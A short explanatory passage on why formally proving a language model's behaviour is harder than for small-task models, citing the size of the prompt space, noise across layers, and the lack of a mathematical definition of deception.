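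Proving how a language model behaves is far harder than proving how a model trained on a small task behaves. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens, and more noise can build up with each additional layer. The small tasks also have a formula for the right answer, whereas a proof that a model never deceives anyone would first need a mathematical definition of deception.
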